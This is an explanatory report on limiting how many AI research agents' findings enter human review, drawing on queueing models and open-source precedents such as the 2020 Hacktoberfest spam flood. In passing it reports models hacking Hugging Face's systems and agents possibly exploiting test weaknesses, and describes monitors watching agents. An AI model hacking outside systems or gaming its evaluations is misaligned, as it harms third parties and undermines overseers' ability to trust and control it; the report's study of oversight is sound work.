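# Limiting the output of AI research agents to what human reviewers can check

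## Why AI research output can outrun the people who check it

An AI research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and writes up research with little human help. AI companies now run thousands of these agents, which can produce results faster than people can check them. Some of these results concern the safety of AI systems, and an uncaught error in them could carry over into the design of the next system. One response is a throttle, which is any rule that limits how many results enter human review or go into use in a given time. Open-source software projects and preprint servers (public archives where researchers post papers before formal review) adopted throttles when submissions flooded them, and a safety team that wants a throttle can learn from their experience.

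### What a reviewer has to do

A finding is one research claim that someone offers for use, together with the experiments, code or proof behind it. The unit matters because agents can spread a single finding over many files. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) similarly defines a "contribution" as work that a person or team is accountable for and that "changes the organization's products or beliefs". Hundreds of agent runs may go into one contribution.

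Suppose an agent reports that a new training method halves the rate at which a chatbot deceives its users. A reviewer first has to read the claim closely enough to know which model was tested, what counted as deception, and what the new rate was compared with. They then check the code and data for problems, such as test questions in the training set or a script that drops crashed runs without reporting them. Next, they rerun the experiment, ideally from different random starting points, to see whether they get the same result. Finally, they judge whether the conclusion follows. Even a reproducible result can mislead here, because a model that has learned to decline half of all questions will also deceive about half as often.

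In a study published in April 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Rerunning the original experiment would not have revealed that, because somebody had to think of trying the method at a larger scale and then pay for the trial.

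### Why the two costs have come apart

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that writing the code, running the experiment and producing the result "now costs almost nothing in human time", though it still takes computing power. For now, people keep an advantage in choosing which problems matter and in deciding which results to trust, which is a large part of a reviewer's work.

Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the total time goes into a step that becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. In an invented example, a researcher needs nine days to produce a finding and a colleague needs one day to review it, so *p* is 0.9. Making production fifty times faster would make the whole process about 8.5 times faster. Even instantaneous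 production would make it only ten times faster, because the day of review remains. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into this limit, with human code review as the slow step.

The reviewer's position is worse than the formula suggests. Nine such researchers used to produce one finding a day, which took one reviewer a full day to check. With agents, they produce fifty a day. A reviewer who still spends a full day on each falls forty-nine findings further behind every day, and one who tries to keep up has less than ten minutes for each. The review load (the number of findings times the reviewer hours each needs) now exceeds review capacity (the reviewer hours available per week at the depth of checking required). Either a backlog (findings that have entered review but have not yet been reviewed) builds up, or the team slides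 into nominal review, which is approval without enough checking to catch errors.

Checking is also getting easier, though unevenly. CORE-Bench tests whether AI systems can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and, by Anthropic's account, had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. AI can therefore do much of the work of rerunning findings that come with tidy code. Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed change to the company's code. A retrospective analysis suggested that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, all of which human engineers had missed, but would have let the rest through. Some results are easy to check. When an agent has to make a program run faster without failing a fixed set of tests, anyone can run the program and time it.

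Most findings are harder to check, and the agents' work is not yet good enough for a team to skip checking it. In November 2026, *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, announced a trial of six models on tasks from the institute's real work. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two models that ranked highest on its own capabilities index.

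### The flood in open-source software

Most of the precedents come from open-source software, where projects publish their code for anyone to read and reuse, often on the hosting website GitHub. A few people have write access, which lets them change the code directly. Everyone else submits a proposed change, called a pull request, which waits in a queue until a maintainer merges it into the code or rejects it. Maintainers are the people who decide what enters the project. The sender has to write the change, but the maintainer has to understand it, test it, and maintain it once it is merged.

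In January 2023 developers were merging about 25 million pull requests a month across GitHub. By 2026 the number had passed 90 million, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. This roughly 3.6-fold rise is a problem because, as the company also observes, reviewing a pull request still takes a human about as long as it ever did. GitHub's own count measures the review load only indirectly, though. It covers the whole site, not just projects that accept work from strangers, and part of the growth comes from more people writing software. It also leaves out every pull request that a maintainer read and rejected, or never reached.

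Making work easier to produce also removed a filter. When contributing to an open source project meant joining a mailing list, learning the project's customs and formatting a change by hand, most people who got through had engaged with the project, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. That effort helped maintainers decide where to spend their time, though it did not guarantee quality and kept some good people out. A tool can now generate a pull request in seconds. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after AI-generated reports multiplied and each took hours to validate. GitHub also notes that the sender may get the credit while the maintainer gets the burden. A research organization can create the same imbalance if it rewards teams for the findings their agents produce and leaves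 the checking to someone else.

### How large the flow of AI research has become

The clearest figures on automated AI research come from the companies that do it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI. At this level, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was at the top level, where the system operates with no human in the loop. Bodkin and colleagues point out that, as "leads" is defined, the human approves the output but doesn't have to understand it.

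According to the same report, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitors watch these agents. Mint reports that one monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious reach a human. The monitors look for dangerous behavior rather than mistaken conclusions, so the figure of 50 doesn't measure how many findings people review. It does suggest how selective a company has to be about what people review at this scale.

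Anthropic said in a filing with the US securities regulator that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that the daily volume of code per engineer in that quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Volume of code is a poor measure of findings, or even of useful work. Anthropic said that an earlier figure, an eightfold rise, almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. A study of the company's own workforce is more informative. It found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes one engineer who described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking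 for my attention".

All of these numbers are self-reported. Anthropic derived the 26% from internal work records, including Slack messages, and calls the index behind it a prototype.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model on GitHub, where outsiders can inspect them, and claimed progress on 372 problems. It says it gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate "very very roughly" that this computing costs $100 to $1,000 per result. The average may leave out the problems the model failed to solve. If it does, and each failure cost as much as a success, the cost per result would be about eleven times higher, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000. Even that is little next to the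 cost of checking, since experts typically need months or even years to review a major result (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

Mathematics should be easier to check than most research, because a computer can check some proofs. In Lean, a programming language for this purpose, a program that runs without errors certifies that each step of a proof follows from the ones before. About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts came with such a certificate. People had to check the rest by reading them, and they soon found errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three within a day because a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI revised fourteen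 more. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in frontier mathematics, and the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Nobody can yet give an error rate, because the known errors are only the ones somebody happened to look for.

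Even after a computer has verified a proof, people may still have to work out exactly what was proved. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI's model had earlier produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, in about 88 hours, with 17 more for formalization and verification. Four weeks after the solution was published, a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the proof in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

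The manuscripts are public, so anyone can count them. OpenAI is the only source for the number of problems attempted, the computing used per result, and the claim that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat that last claim as unverified until others can replicate it.

Researchers have long worried that AI systems would one day produce work too difficult for any human to judge. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of work threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before that. OpenAI's mathematics release supports them only in part, because its results were hard to understand as well as numerous. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* reports that one senior mathematician found a paper on a favorite problem of his so unintelligible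 that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. For a team planning its reviews, difficulty adds to the problem of volume because an obscure finding takes more hours to check. Checking is probably harder still in empirical safety research, where no equivalent of the proof checker Lean exists for the claim that a training method makes a model more honest.

### Where the work can be slowed

An organization can intervene at four points. It can slow the agents themselves, as OpenAI did when it paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). This is an imprecise way to handle a shortage of reviewers, because it also stops agents that do harmless work or help with the checking. The organization can instead keep the agents running but slow the production of findings, by setting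 fewer questions or requiring more replication before an agent writes anything up. If OpenAI had posed 400 problems instead of 4,000, the same success rate would have produced about 37 results.

Limiting admission to review restricts what enters the reviewers' queue without restricting what agents produce. GitHub does this with pull request limits, which cap how many proposed changes a person without write access can have open at once. OpenAI did something comparable in October 2026, when it gave a claimed proof about Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, to a committee of five physicists. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wants to be convinced that the 1,147-page proof is correct before releasing it to everyone else. The overflow consists of findings that agents have produced but that a limit keeps out of review.

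Finally, a team can restrict how people act on findings. It may let a finding circulate freely but forbid anyone to train a model on it, or change a safeguard because of it, until a reviewer has approved it. Bodkin and colleagues propose a check of this sort, in which auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work and its development stops if those people cannot explain it.

From here on, this report mainly covers limits on which findings enter review and which ones people can act on. Open-source maintainers never controlled how fast strangers wrote code, so their lessons are about limiting what enters their projects. A safety team often has just as little control over agents that other teams run. The two limits also depend on each other. If a team restricts what enters review but not what people can use, they can build on the findings left out without anyone reviewing them.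 The team has to decide how many findings to admit each week, from which agents and colleagues, and how much delay to its own safety research it will accept while other AI research speeds up.

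## Measuring review capacity and the load on it

A team needs a throttle when its review load exceeds its review capacity. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the condition for proper review as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of submissions in a given period, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and *C* is review capacity.

In an invented example that later sections reuse, a safety team has six reviewers who each spend 10 hours a week on reviewing, and each finding takes 5 hours to review. The team can review 12 findings a week in its 60 hours. Its agents produce 200 a week, which would take 1,000 hours. The team would need 100 reviewers to review them all properly, and its six reviewers could get through them only by spending 18 minutes on each.

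Such a team may not notice how many errors it misses, whether it lets a backlog build up or reviews findings only nominally, because it can count only the errors it catches. Suppose 20 of the 200 findings are wrong, and careful review would catch 16 of them but hurried review catches 4. The team might see the lower count and conclude that its agents have improved. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

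### What to count

The hours of the scarcest reviewers determine *C*. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical model of people reviewing AI output, defines capacity this way because senior specialists often run out of time before anyone else. If every finding in the example needs 2 hours from one of two senior reviewers, the team can finish only 10 findings a week, although its total hours would allow 12.

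Review capacity can also shrink. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models academic peer review, in which reviewers volunteer time according to how much they expect it to contribute and what else they could do with it. In the model, once AI has made research easy enough to produce, reviewer capacity never rises and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. This result applies only partly to companies, because they can assign reviewing hours to staff. But a researcher who could spend the time directing agents has a similar reason to keep a review short.

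Naito divides *L* into triage, judgment and response. Triage here means identifying what kind of statement one is reading, and so which standard applies to it. For example, a reviewer who reads that a new training method "makes the model more honest" has to work out whether the agent measured this, inferred it or guessed it. Judgment is the evaluation, such as rerunning the experiment and checking whether the conclusion follows. Response is the work that a verdict creates, such as writing reasons for a rejection or changing a safeguard.

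More accurate agents would not reduce these three kinds of work equally. Judgment may take less effort, though partly because reviewers check less when errors are rare, and people tend to miss rare errors. The work of responding grows with the number of accepted findings. Naito expects triage to keep taking a lot of effort because general-purpose models can produce any kind of statement. This seems less certain inside a laboratory, which can require its agents to report measurements separately from interpretations. Naito also acknowledges that nobody has measured how much work uncertainty about a text's origin adds to triage.

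NeurIPS, a large AI conference, provides a real value of *L*. It received 30,709 submissions in 2026 and spent about 184,000 expert hours reviewing them, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). That is about 6 hours per paper, or 2 hours for each of three reviews. This may not be enough. On two occasions the conference had two committees review the same papers, and the second rejected half of what the first had accepted. Some of that disagreement presumably reflects taste, but it is still a reason not to assume that the hours reviewers spend are the hours they need.

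Records from an overloaded team are especially misleading. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer looks at a draft's warning signs and checks it only if the risk of error seems high enough to justify the time. As the queue grows, each hour of checking delays more work, so the reviewer requires a higher risk before checking a draft. In one of their worked cases, risky drafts become more common and this threshold rises from 11% to 33%. Reviewers therefore skip more drafts even though more of them need checking. A team that timed its reviews in such a period might record one hour per finding and conclude that it could handle 60 a week. A better measure would be the time taken to review a sample to the required depth, with no queue waiting.

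*V* has to include repeat reviews. *Science Utopia?* (2026) describes a simulation of academic research built with language models. Adding researchers left the workload near its starting level, at 2.07 reviews a year per active reviewer, presumably because the newcomers reviewed papers too. Letting authors resubmit rejected papers raised it to 6.64, even when the number of researchers did not grow. In the running example, suppose reviewers return a fifth of the findings they see, and each returned finding gets another full review with the same chance of being returned. The average finding then takes 6.25 hours in total, and the team can complete 9.6 a week instead of 12.

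### From a backlog to a waiting time

If the team in the example admits all 200 findings to review, its backlog grows by 188 a week and reaches 752 after four weeks. Little's law, a basic result about queues, converts a backlog into a waiting time. It states that the average number of items in a system equals their average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. If ten people an hour enter a shop and each stays for half an hour, the shop contains five people on average. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains that the law holds because anyone standing in a queue is also accumulating waiting time, so the same total can be used to calculate both averages. The law applies regardless of the order in which people are served.

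By Little's law, the average time an item spends in a queue is the number of items in the queue divided by the rate at which they pass through. With 752 findings waiting and 12 reviewed a week, the wait is about 63 weeks. A queue that grows every week has no settled average, so this figure is the time the team would need to clear the backlog if it admitted no new findings. If reviewers work in order of arrival, it is also how long the last finding in line will wait.

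The average wait so far looks much less alarming. Over the four weeks, 200 findings arrived each week and the backlog averaged about 376. Little also proves a version of the law for a limited period, which gives an average wait so far of less than two weeks. A team that tracked only this average would discover the problem late.

Long queues also create extra work. Little describes a load test in which response time rose slowly until the server was handling about 18 requests a second, then rose sharply. Little interprets this as the server slowing down because it had to keep track of so many waiting requests. Reviewers with 752 findings waiting would likewise spend hours sorting them and looking for duplicates, and the 63-week estimate doesn't include that time.

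### Why admissions have to stay below capacity

The team can review 12 findings a week but cannot safely admit that many, because arrivals and review times vary. In a quiet week reviewers run out of findings, and they cannot save the unused hours for a busy one. In the simplest queue model, the average time from admission to decision is 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both measured in findings per week.

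| Findings admitted per week | Share of capacity used | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 75% | one third of a week | 3 |
| 11 | 92% | 1 week | 11 |
| 11.8 | 98% | 5 weeks | 59 |

An increase from 9 to 11 findings a week adds two thirds of a week to the average time, and a further increase of less than one finding a week adds another four weeks.

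The model assumes that findings arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that a single reviewer handles them in order and never turns any away. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are shorter than average and a few are very long. Treating six people as one fast reviewer makes the first row too optimistic, because someone with 10 hours a week needs half a week for a 5-hour finding even when there is no queue. A version with six separate reviewers gives about 0.6, 1.3 and 5.3 weeks. The assumption about arrivals is also doubtful, because AI agents may finish a whole batch at once, which would lengthen waits. A laboratory could shorten waits by spacing out its agents' submissions.

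Variation in review time matters as much as the average. In the more general formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use, the wait before a review starts is proportional to (1 + *c*²)/2, where *c*² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. The simplest model has *c*² = 1. Suppose nine findings in ten take 2 hours to review and the tenth takes 32. The average is still 5 hours, but *c*² is about 3.2, and the wait roughly doubles, from about 0.9 weeks to 1.9 at 11 findings a week. A team that gets a few very long reviews among many quick ones should therefore leave more capacity unused or handle the long ones separately.

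### Why hiring falls behind

Naito's Proposition 1 is that steady hiring eventually fails to keep up with a compounding load, even if the team starts with capacity to spare. A load that grows by a fraction *g* each year is (1 + *g*)ᵗ times its original size after *t* years. Let *s* be the starting capacity divided by the starting load. In the simpler case where capacity stays fixed, overload begins when (1 + *g*)ᵗ = *s*, so *t* = ln *s* / ln(1 + *g*).

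A team with twice the capacity it needs and a load growing by 30% a year reaches overload after ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. If it doubles its reviewers at the start, *s* becomes 4 and overload comes after 5.3 years. Each further doubling adds the same 2.6 years but takes twice as many new reviewers as the last, so hiring delays overload only logarithmically. Doubling capacity always delays overload by the time the load takes to double. If agents' output doubled every four months and each finding took as long to review as before, doubling the team would delay overload by four months.

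Hiring every year helps more than hiring once. In the same example, adding a fifth of the original team each year postpones overload from 2.6 years to about 5.5. But a load that grows by 30% a year eventually exceeds any capacity that grows by a fixed amount each year, so the reviewing staff would also have to grow by 30% a year to keep up indefinitely. Cutting the load once, like hiring once, only delays overload. At the same growth rate, even a permanent cut of 95% delays it by only 11.4 years.

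Slowing growth has a larger effect. Halving the growth rate from 30% to 15% a year multiplies the remaining time by about 1.9, and if growth stops while the team still has spare capacity, the team never becomes overloaded. A limit on the number of submissions stops growth in *V* but not in *L*, because people who are allowed fewer submissions can put more into each one.

All of this depends on the load compounding for years, which a laboratory's computing budget might prevent. The proposition also assumes the team starts with spare capacity. The team in the running example has a load almost 17 times its capacity, so it needs a limit now.

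### What a cap on review hours guarantees

Naito proposes capping the hours reviewers spend in each period, however much work arrives, and moving unfinished work to the next period. According to Proposition 2, the cap protects reviewers but does not by itself keep the backlog within bounds. Reviewers have no need to rush, because their hours cannot exceed the cap even if the team has badly underestimated how long findings take to review. The backlog stays bounded only if, over the long run, the admitted findings need no more hours than the cap allows.

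In the running example, a cap of 60 hours a week would give 12 findings their full 5 hours each, but the backlog would still grow by 188 a week. The team also has to limit admissions to 12 a week at most, and to about 11 if it wants decisions within a week on average. Admitting 11 means taking roughly one finding in eighteen, or one in thirty-six if output doubled to 400 a week. As long as output compounds and capacity doesn't, the share the team can admit keeps falling toward zero.

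Naito argues that this is still an improvement because the institution now has to choose openly what to review, whereas before, review quality declined without anyone deciding that it should. A later section covers the proposal's deliberately slow route for submissions above the limit.

### How far to trust the model

Naito describes *V* × *L* ≤ *C* as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic is sound, but no institution's records yet show the workload at which review starts to fail. Naito suggests that an institution plot its reviewers' workload against the errors they miss and the decisions they reverse, and set the cap below the point where these begin to rise. Audits with planted errors could then detect any later decline in review quality.

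Naito offers an uncertainty analysis instead of data. A computer drew growth rates and other quantities at random from assumed ranges 100,000 times and recorded when load first exceeded capacity. Load started at 10 to 50% of capacity, submissions grew by 10 to 27% a year, and the hours needed for each submission grew by 10 to 40% a year. One policy only added reviewers, increasing capacity each year by 10 to 20% of its original level. The other also capped submissions at twice their initial number and discouraged burdensome ones with a score based on countable features such as length. Naito assumed that running these controls would reduce the yearly addition to capacity to between 2 and 8%. Overload came later under the second policy in 91.2% of draws. The median delay was three years, and overload typically came in year 8 instead of year 5.

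As Naito says, the 91.2% summarizes the assumptions and is not evidence that the design works. The weakest assumptions concern the score, which no institution has tried. If submitters learn to get around the score within about six years, the alternative outlasts plain hiring in fewer than half of the draws.

The case for limiting the number of submissions is stronger. If the limit takes no resources away from reviewing, it never does worse than hiring alone, and when submissions grow by 50 to 100% a year, it prevents overload for longer in about 80% of draws. When the hours per submission stay constant, the limit prevents overload for all thirty simulated years. This follows from the set-up, in which the load starts at no more than half of capacity and can at most double.

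### When a laboratory controls its own agents

Naito restricts the argument to settings where errors can do severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical check can establish correctness, people or organizations are accountable for the errors, and anyone may submit work. Many safety findings plausibly meet the first three conditions, except those a computer can check, such as Lean proofs. A laboratory that runs its own agents does not meet the fourth. Naito gives the similar example of a hospital whose fixed medical staff use AI to help with diagnosis. Because the hospital controls the caseload, better supervision may be able to keep up with it.

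Laboratories can control their agents in some detail. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five agents worked in parallel for at most 48 hours to correct a single fault in a model's behavior, with a cap on computing for each training run. They posted their results to a shared leaderboard, and each research run ended with one method, the highest-scoring on the board. If reviewers check only that method, they have one finding to review per research run, however many methods the agents tried. The top method may have scored well by exploiting a weakness in the test. The experiment used a separate evaluator with data hidden from the agents, which should reduce that risk.

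Such a laboratory chooses the growth rate in Proposition 1. It can also move computing from producing findings to checking them. Suppose the agents in the running example produced 25 findings a week instead of 200 and used the saved computing to replicate each one and organize the evidence, so that a review took 2 hours instead of 5. The load would be 50 hours a week against a capacity of 60, and the average time to decision in the simplest queue model would be a fifth of a week.

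It is uncertain whether machines can save reviewers that much time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie and Ye, 2026) tested an AI system that screens AI-generated solutions to hard problems before experts see them. On average, experts had to review 46% fewer invalid solutions than with voting-based methods under the same tight limit on rejecting valid ones. Even if screening removed 46% of all 200 findings in the example, the remaining 108 would be nine times what the team can review.

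Errors that the agents miss also take up human time later. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, AI help can relieve an overloaded team only if checking its output, plus the expected time spent repairing missed errors, takes fewer hours than doing the work without it. Suppose a reviewer spends 2 hours on a finding that agents have already replicated, and one such finding in ten contains a missed error that later takes 20 hours to repair. The expected total is then 4 hours per finding, so the team saves one hour instead of three compared with a 5-hour review that misses nothing. Naito objects more generally that people must in turn verify any AI system that verifies AI output. They can do this on a sample, though, which takes far less time than reviewing everything.

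Controlling the agents also requires the people who set the agents' budget to care about the reviewers' time. When other teams run the agents and leave the checking to the safety team, its reviewers face something close to the open submission that Naito assumes, even if everyone works for the same company.

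## Letting recipients opt in: the Hacktoberfest flood of 2020

A safety team often cannot control how much other people's agents produce, but it can choose which work to receive. Open-source maintainers gained a similar choice in October 2020, three days into Hacktoberfest, an event that had flooded them with worthless pull requests.

### A T-shirt for four pull requests

DigitalOcean, which rents out cloud servers, has run Hacktoberfest every October since 2014 to encourage people to contribute to open-source software. In 2020, it promised a T-shirt or a planted tree to anyone who made four valid pull requests, and planned to ship 70,000 shirts (DigitalOcean, 2020).

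A pull request to any public project on GitHub could count, even if the project's maintainers had never heard of the event. It lost credit only if a maintainer labeled it "spam" or "invalid" within seven days. Maintainers could email the company to ask it to exclude their projects. One of the organizers conceded in the GitHub discussion thread *re-evaluate and discuss participation rules* that this had not worked.

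In 2020, a YouTuber with an audience of about 672,000 demonstrated how to make a pull request, using a trivial change as the example. According to *How one guy ruined hacktoberfest2020 drama*, viewers copied him, and DigitalOcean traced most of the spam to one participant with a large online audience. The YouTuber replied that he had told viewers to make legitimate contributions and had picked an unmaintained project for the demonstration. Haggans (2020), writing for DigitalOcean, says the flood lasted from 30 September to 3 October and contained more poor-quality contributions than the company or GitHub had ever seen.

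### What the flood cost maintainers

Domenic Denicola, who helped maintain the HTML standard for web pages, described the first hours on domenic.me. He and his colleagues had closed 11 spam pull requests to one project that day, and more were arriving at about four an hour. A maintainer had to open each one, decide whether it was spam, close it, label it, lock the discussion and report the sender to GitHub. Each pull request also notified the 485 people who followed the project, for a total of more than 5,300 notifications. Denicola called the event "a corporate-sponsored distributed denial of service attack", a term for knocking a website offline by sending it more requests than it can handle.

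Some spam took effort to recognize. *Hacktoberfest Spam* (Pal, 2020) describes a pull request that changed "this book" to "the book" without explanation. Pal recognized it as spam only after looking at the sender's profile and finding similar edits to other people's projects. A laboratory could spare its reviewers some of this work by comparing all its agents' submissions across teams.

The rules left the cleanup to maintainers who had not asked to take part. *Spamtoberfest* (2020), a blog post by the founder of a company that competes with GitHub, quotes DigitalOcean's advice that maintainers label and close spam themselves, and GitHub's reply that it did not enforce Hacktoberfest's rules. Labels did little to deter spammers because, as Denicola pointed out, a sender who lost credit at one project could keep trying others until they found a maintainer who was away that week or didn't bother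 to label. Maintainers could also turn on GitHub's temporary interaction limits, but these also shut out genuine newcomers.

Other maintainers thought the critics exaggerated. Gornicki reports in *Is Hacktoberfest Good For Maintainers?* that his project, AsyncAPI, gained 26 new contributors, merged 70 pull requests and received only two spam ones. He adds that closing a spam pull request takes three clicks. In *Hacktoberfest 2020*, Peter (2020) counted 129 pull requests to bat, a command-line tool he maintains. He and his colleagues rejected three, and none was spam. Most of the 129 were small additions to tests or documentation, which he found useful, although newcomers' work took somewhat more effort to review than usual.

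These experiences are compatible with Denicola's. Peter signed bat up for contributions and wrote three sets of instructions for newcomers. Gornicki spent about eight workdays preparing, mostly on a list of 78 tasks, and accepts that a better-known project might have received more spam. The event helped maintainers who wanted newcomers and had made time for them. It may also have brought projects some lasting help, since Ouf and Guizani (2026), in *Same Project, Different Start*, found that newcomers from such events stayed longer than comparable newcomers. But it imposed the same work on maintainers who had not asked or planned for it.

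### The rule of 3 October

DigitalOcean apologized to maintainers in a statement quoted in Changelog's *Hacktoberfest responds with a commitment to reducing spam*. It also changed which pull requests counted, starting at 12:00 UTC on 3 October. A maintainer could opt a whole project in by adding "hacktoberfest" to its topics, the tags that describe a project on GitHub. A pull request to that project earned credit if a maintainer merged it, approved it or labeled it "hacktoberfest-accepted". Maintainers could also use the label to opt in a single pull request, and DEV (2020), a co-sponsor of the event, confirmed that this worked in any public project, with or without the topic. Maintainers had until 1 November to merge, approve or label pull requests.

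| What the maintainer did | Before the change | After it, in a project with the topic | After it, in a project without the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged or approved the pull request | Credit | Credit | No credit |
| Labeled it "hacktoberfest-accepted" | Label not yet in use | Credit | Credit |
| Nothing | Credit | No credit | No credit |
| Labeled it "spam" or "invalid" | No credit | No credit | No credit |

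DigitalOcean honored each valid pull request made before the change, so a participant who had already made two needed two more under the new rule. It also extended the waiting period from 7 days to 14 before a pull request finally counted. An organizer explained in the GitHub discussion that the longer wait gave maintainers time to correct mistakes and the company time to react to new kinds of spam.

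The rule changed which contributions earned credit, but anyone could still send a pull request to any public project, and the maintainer still had to deal with it. DigitalOcean was counting on people who wanted a shirt to stop sending pull requests that would not earn one.

The third row of the table mattered most, because busy maintainers often do nothing. If half of all maintainers label spam when they see it, a participant who sent eight worthless pull requests under the old rule could expect four to count. Under the new rule, if maintainers accept one worthless pull request in fifty, the same participant would need to send about 200 for four to count.

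Participants could avoid those odds by sending pull requests to friends. *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*, a retrospective based on an interview with one of the organizers, says that some people set up fake projects and approved their friends' pull requests. DigitalOcean excluded some projects that did not follow the event's values, but it mostly tolerated practice projects, because people who used them to earn a shirt were at least not bothering real maintainers.

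The company kept both parts of the rule in 2021, when participants needed four accepted pull requests to projects that had opted in. On the advice of a six-person council from the open-source community, it cut the waiting period back to seven days and began banning people who submitted more than one spam pull request. It also excluded more of the projects that encouraged low-effort work, gave newcomers better guidance and played down the T-shirt. Projects still had to opt in three years later, according to DigitalOcean's *Join us for Hacktoberfest 2024* (2024).

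### What the figures show

Haggans reports 621,104 pull requests for the 2020 event, in the following categories. The shares are percentages of that total.

| Category | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 166,057 | 26.7% |
| Approved | 1,043 | 0.2% |
| Labeled "hacktoberfest-accepted" | 102,231 | 16.5% |
| Qualified before the change of rule | 114,944 | 18.5% |
| Not accepted by a maintainer | 34,595 | 5.6% |
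| Labeled "spam" or "invalid" | 9,598 | 1.5% |
| Sent to projects that did not participate | 172,599 | 27.8% |
| Sent to projects that DigitalOcean excluded | 17,260 | 2.8% |
| Sum of the categories | 618,327 | 99.6% |

The categories add up to 2,777 less than the total, and Haggans does not explain the gap. She says the total covers projects that took part, but the categories come close to it only if the non-participating projects are included. The total therefore probably covers everything registered participants submitted during the event.

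In its review of the 2018 event, DigitalOcean reported that maintainers had labeled 1,861 pull requests invalid in 2017, or 0.8% of the total, and 11,083 in 2018, or 2.7%. Both the number and the share were higher in 2018 than in 2020, which is hard to reconcile with Haggans's statement that the first days of 2020 were the worst the company had seen.

The likely explanation is that labels miss a lot of spam. Somebody has to apply each one, so a maintainer with dozens of bad pull requests may just close them, and in an abandoned project nobody applies labels at all. After 3 October maintainers also had less reason to label anything, since ignoring a pull request was enough to deny it credit. The 114,944 pull requests that qualified before the change may also include a good deal of spam, because the old rule gave credit by default. On the first day, a search of GitHub for "Amazing Project",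 a phrase associated with the copied pull requests, returned 21,177 results, more than twice the number labeled in the whole month, though the search may have caught older or innocent uses of the words. Cowley's *hacktoberfest-data*, a guide to the event's statistics by its lead engineer, acknowledges that the company's data leave out spam that nobody flagged.

The 172,599 pull requests to non-participating projects presumably came after 3 October, since every public project was open to the event before then. They would have made up about a third of all submissions from then on. Some may have been welcome, because Cowley's definition includes anything a registered participant sent to a project that had not opted in, which could be routine work for an employer. Still, the rule did not prevent submissions to projects that had not asked for them.

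Many projects asked for contributions. The number with the "hacktoberfest" topic rose from about 2,000 on 3 October to about 63,000 on 31 October. Participants therefore still had many projects to contribute to under the opt-in rule, although some of the 63,000 were probably practice projects with no real maintainer.

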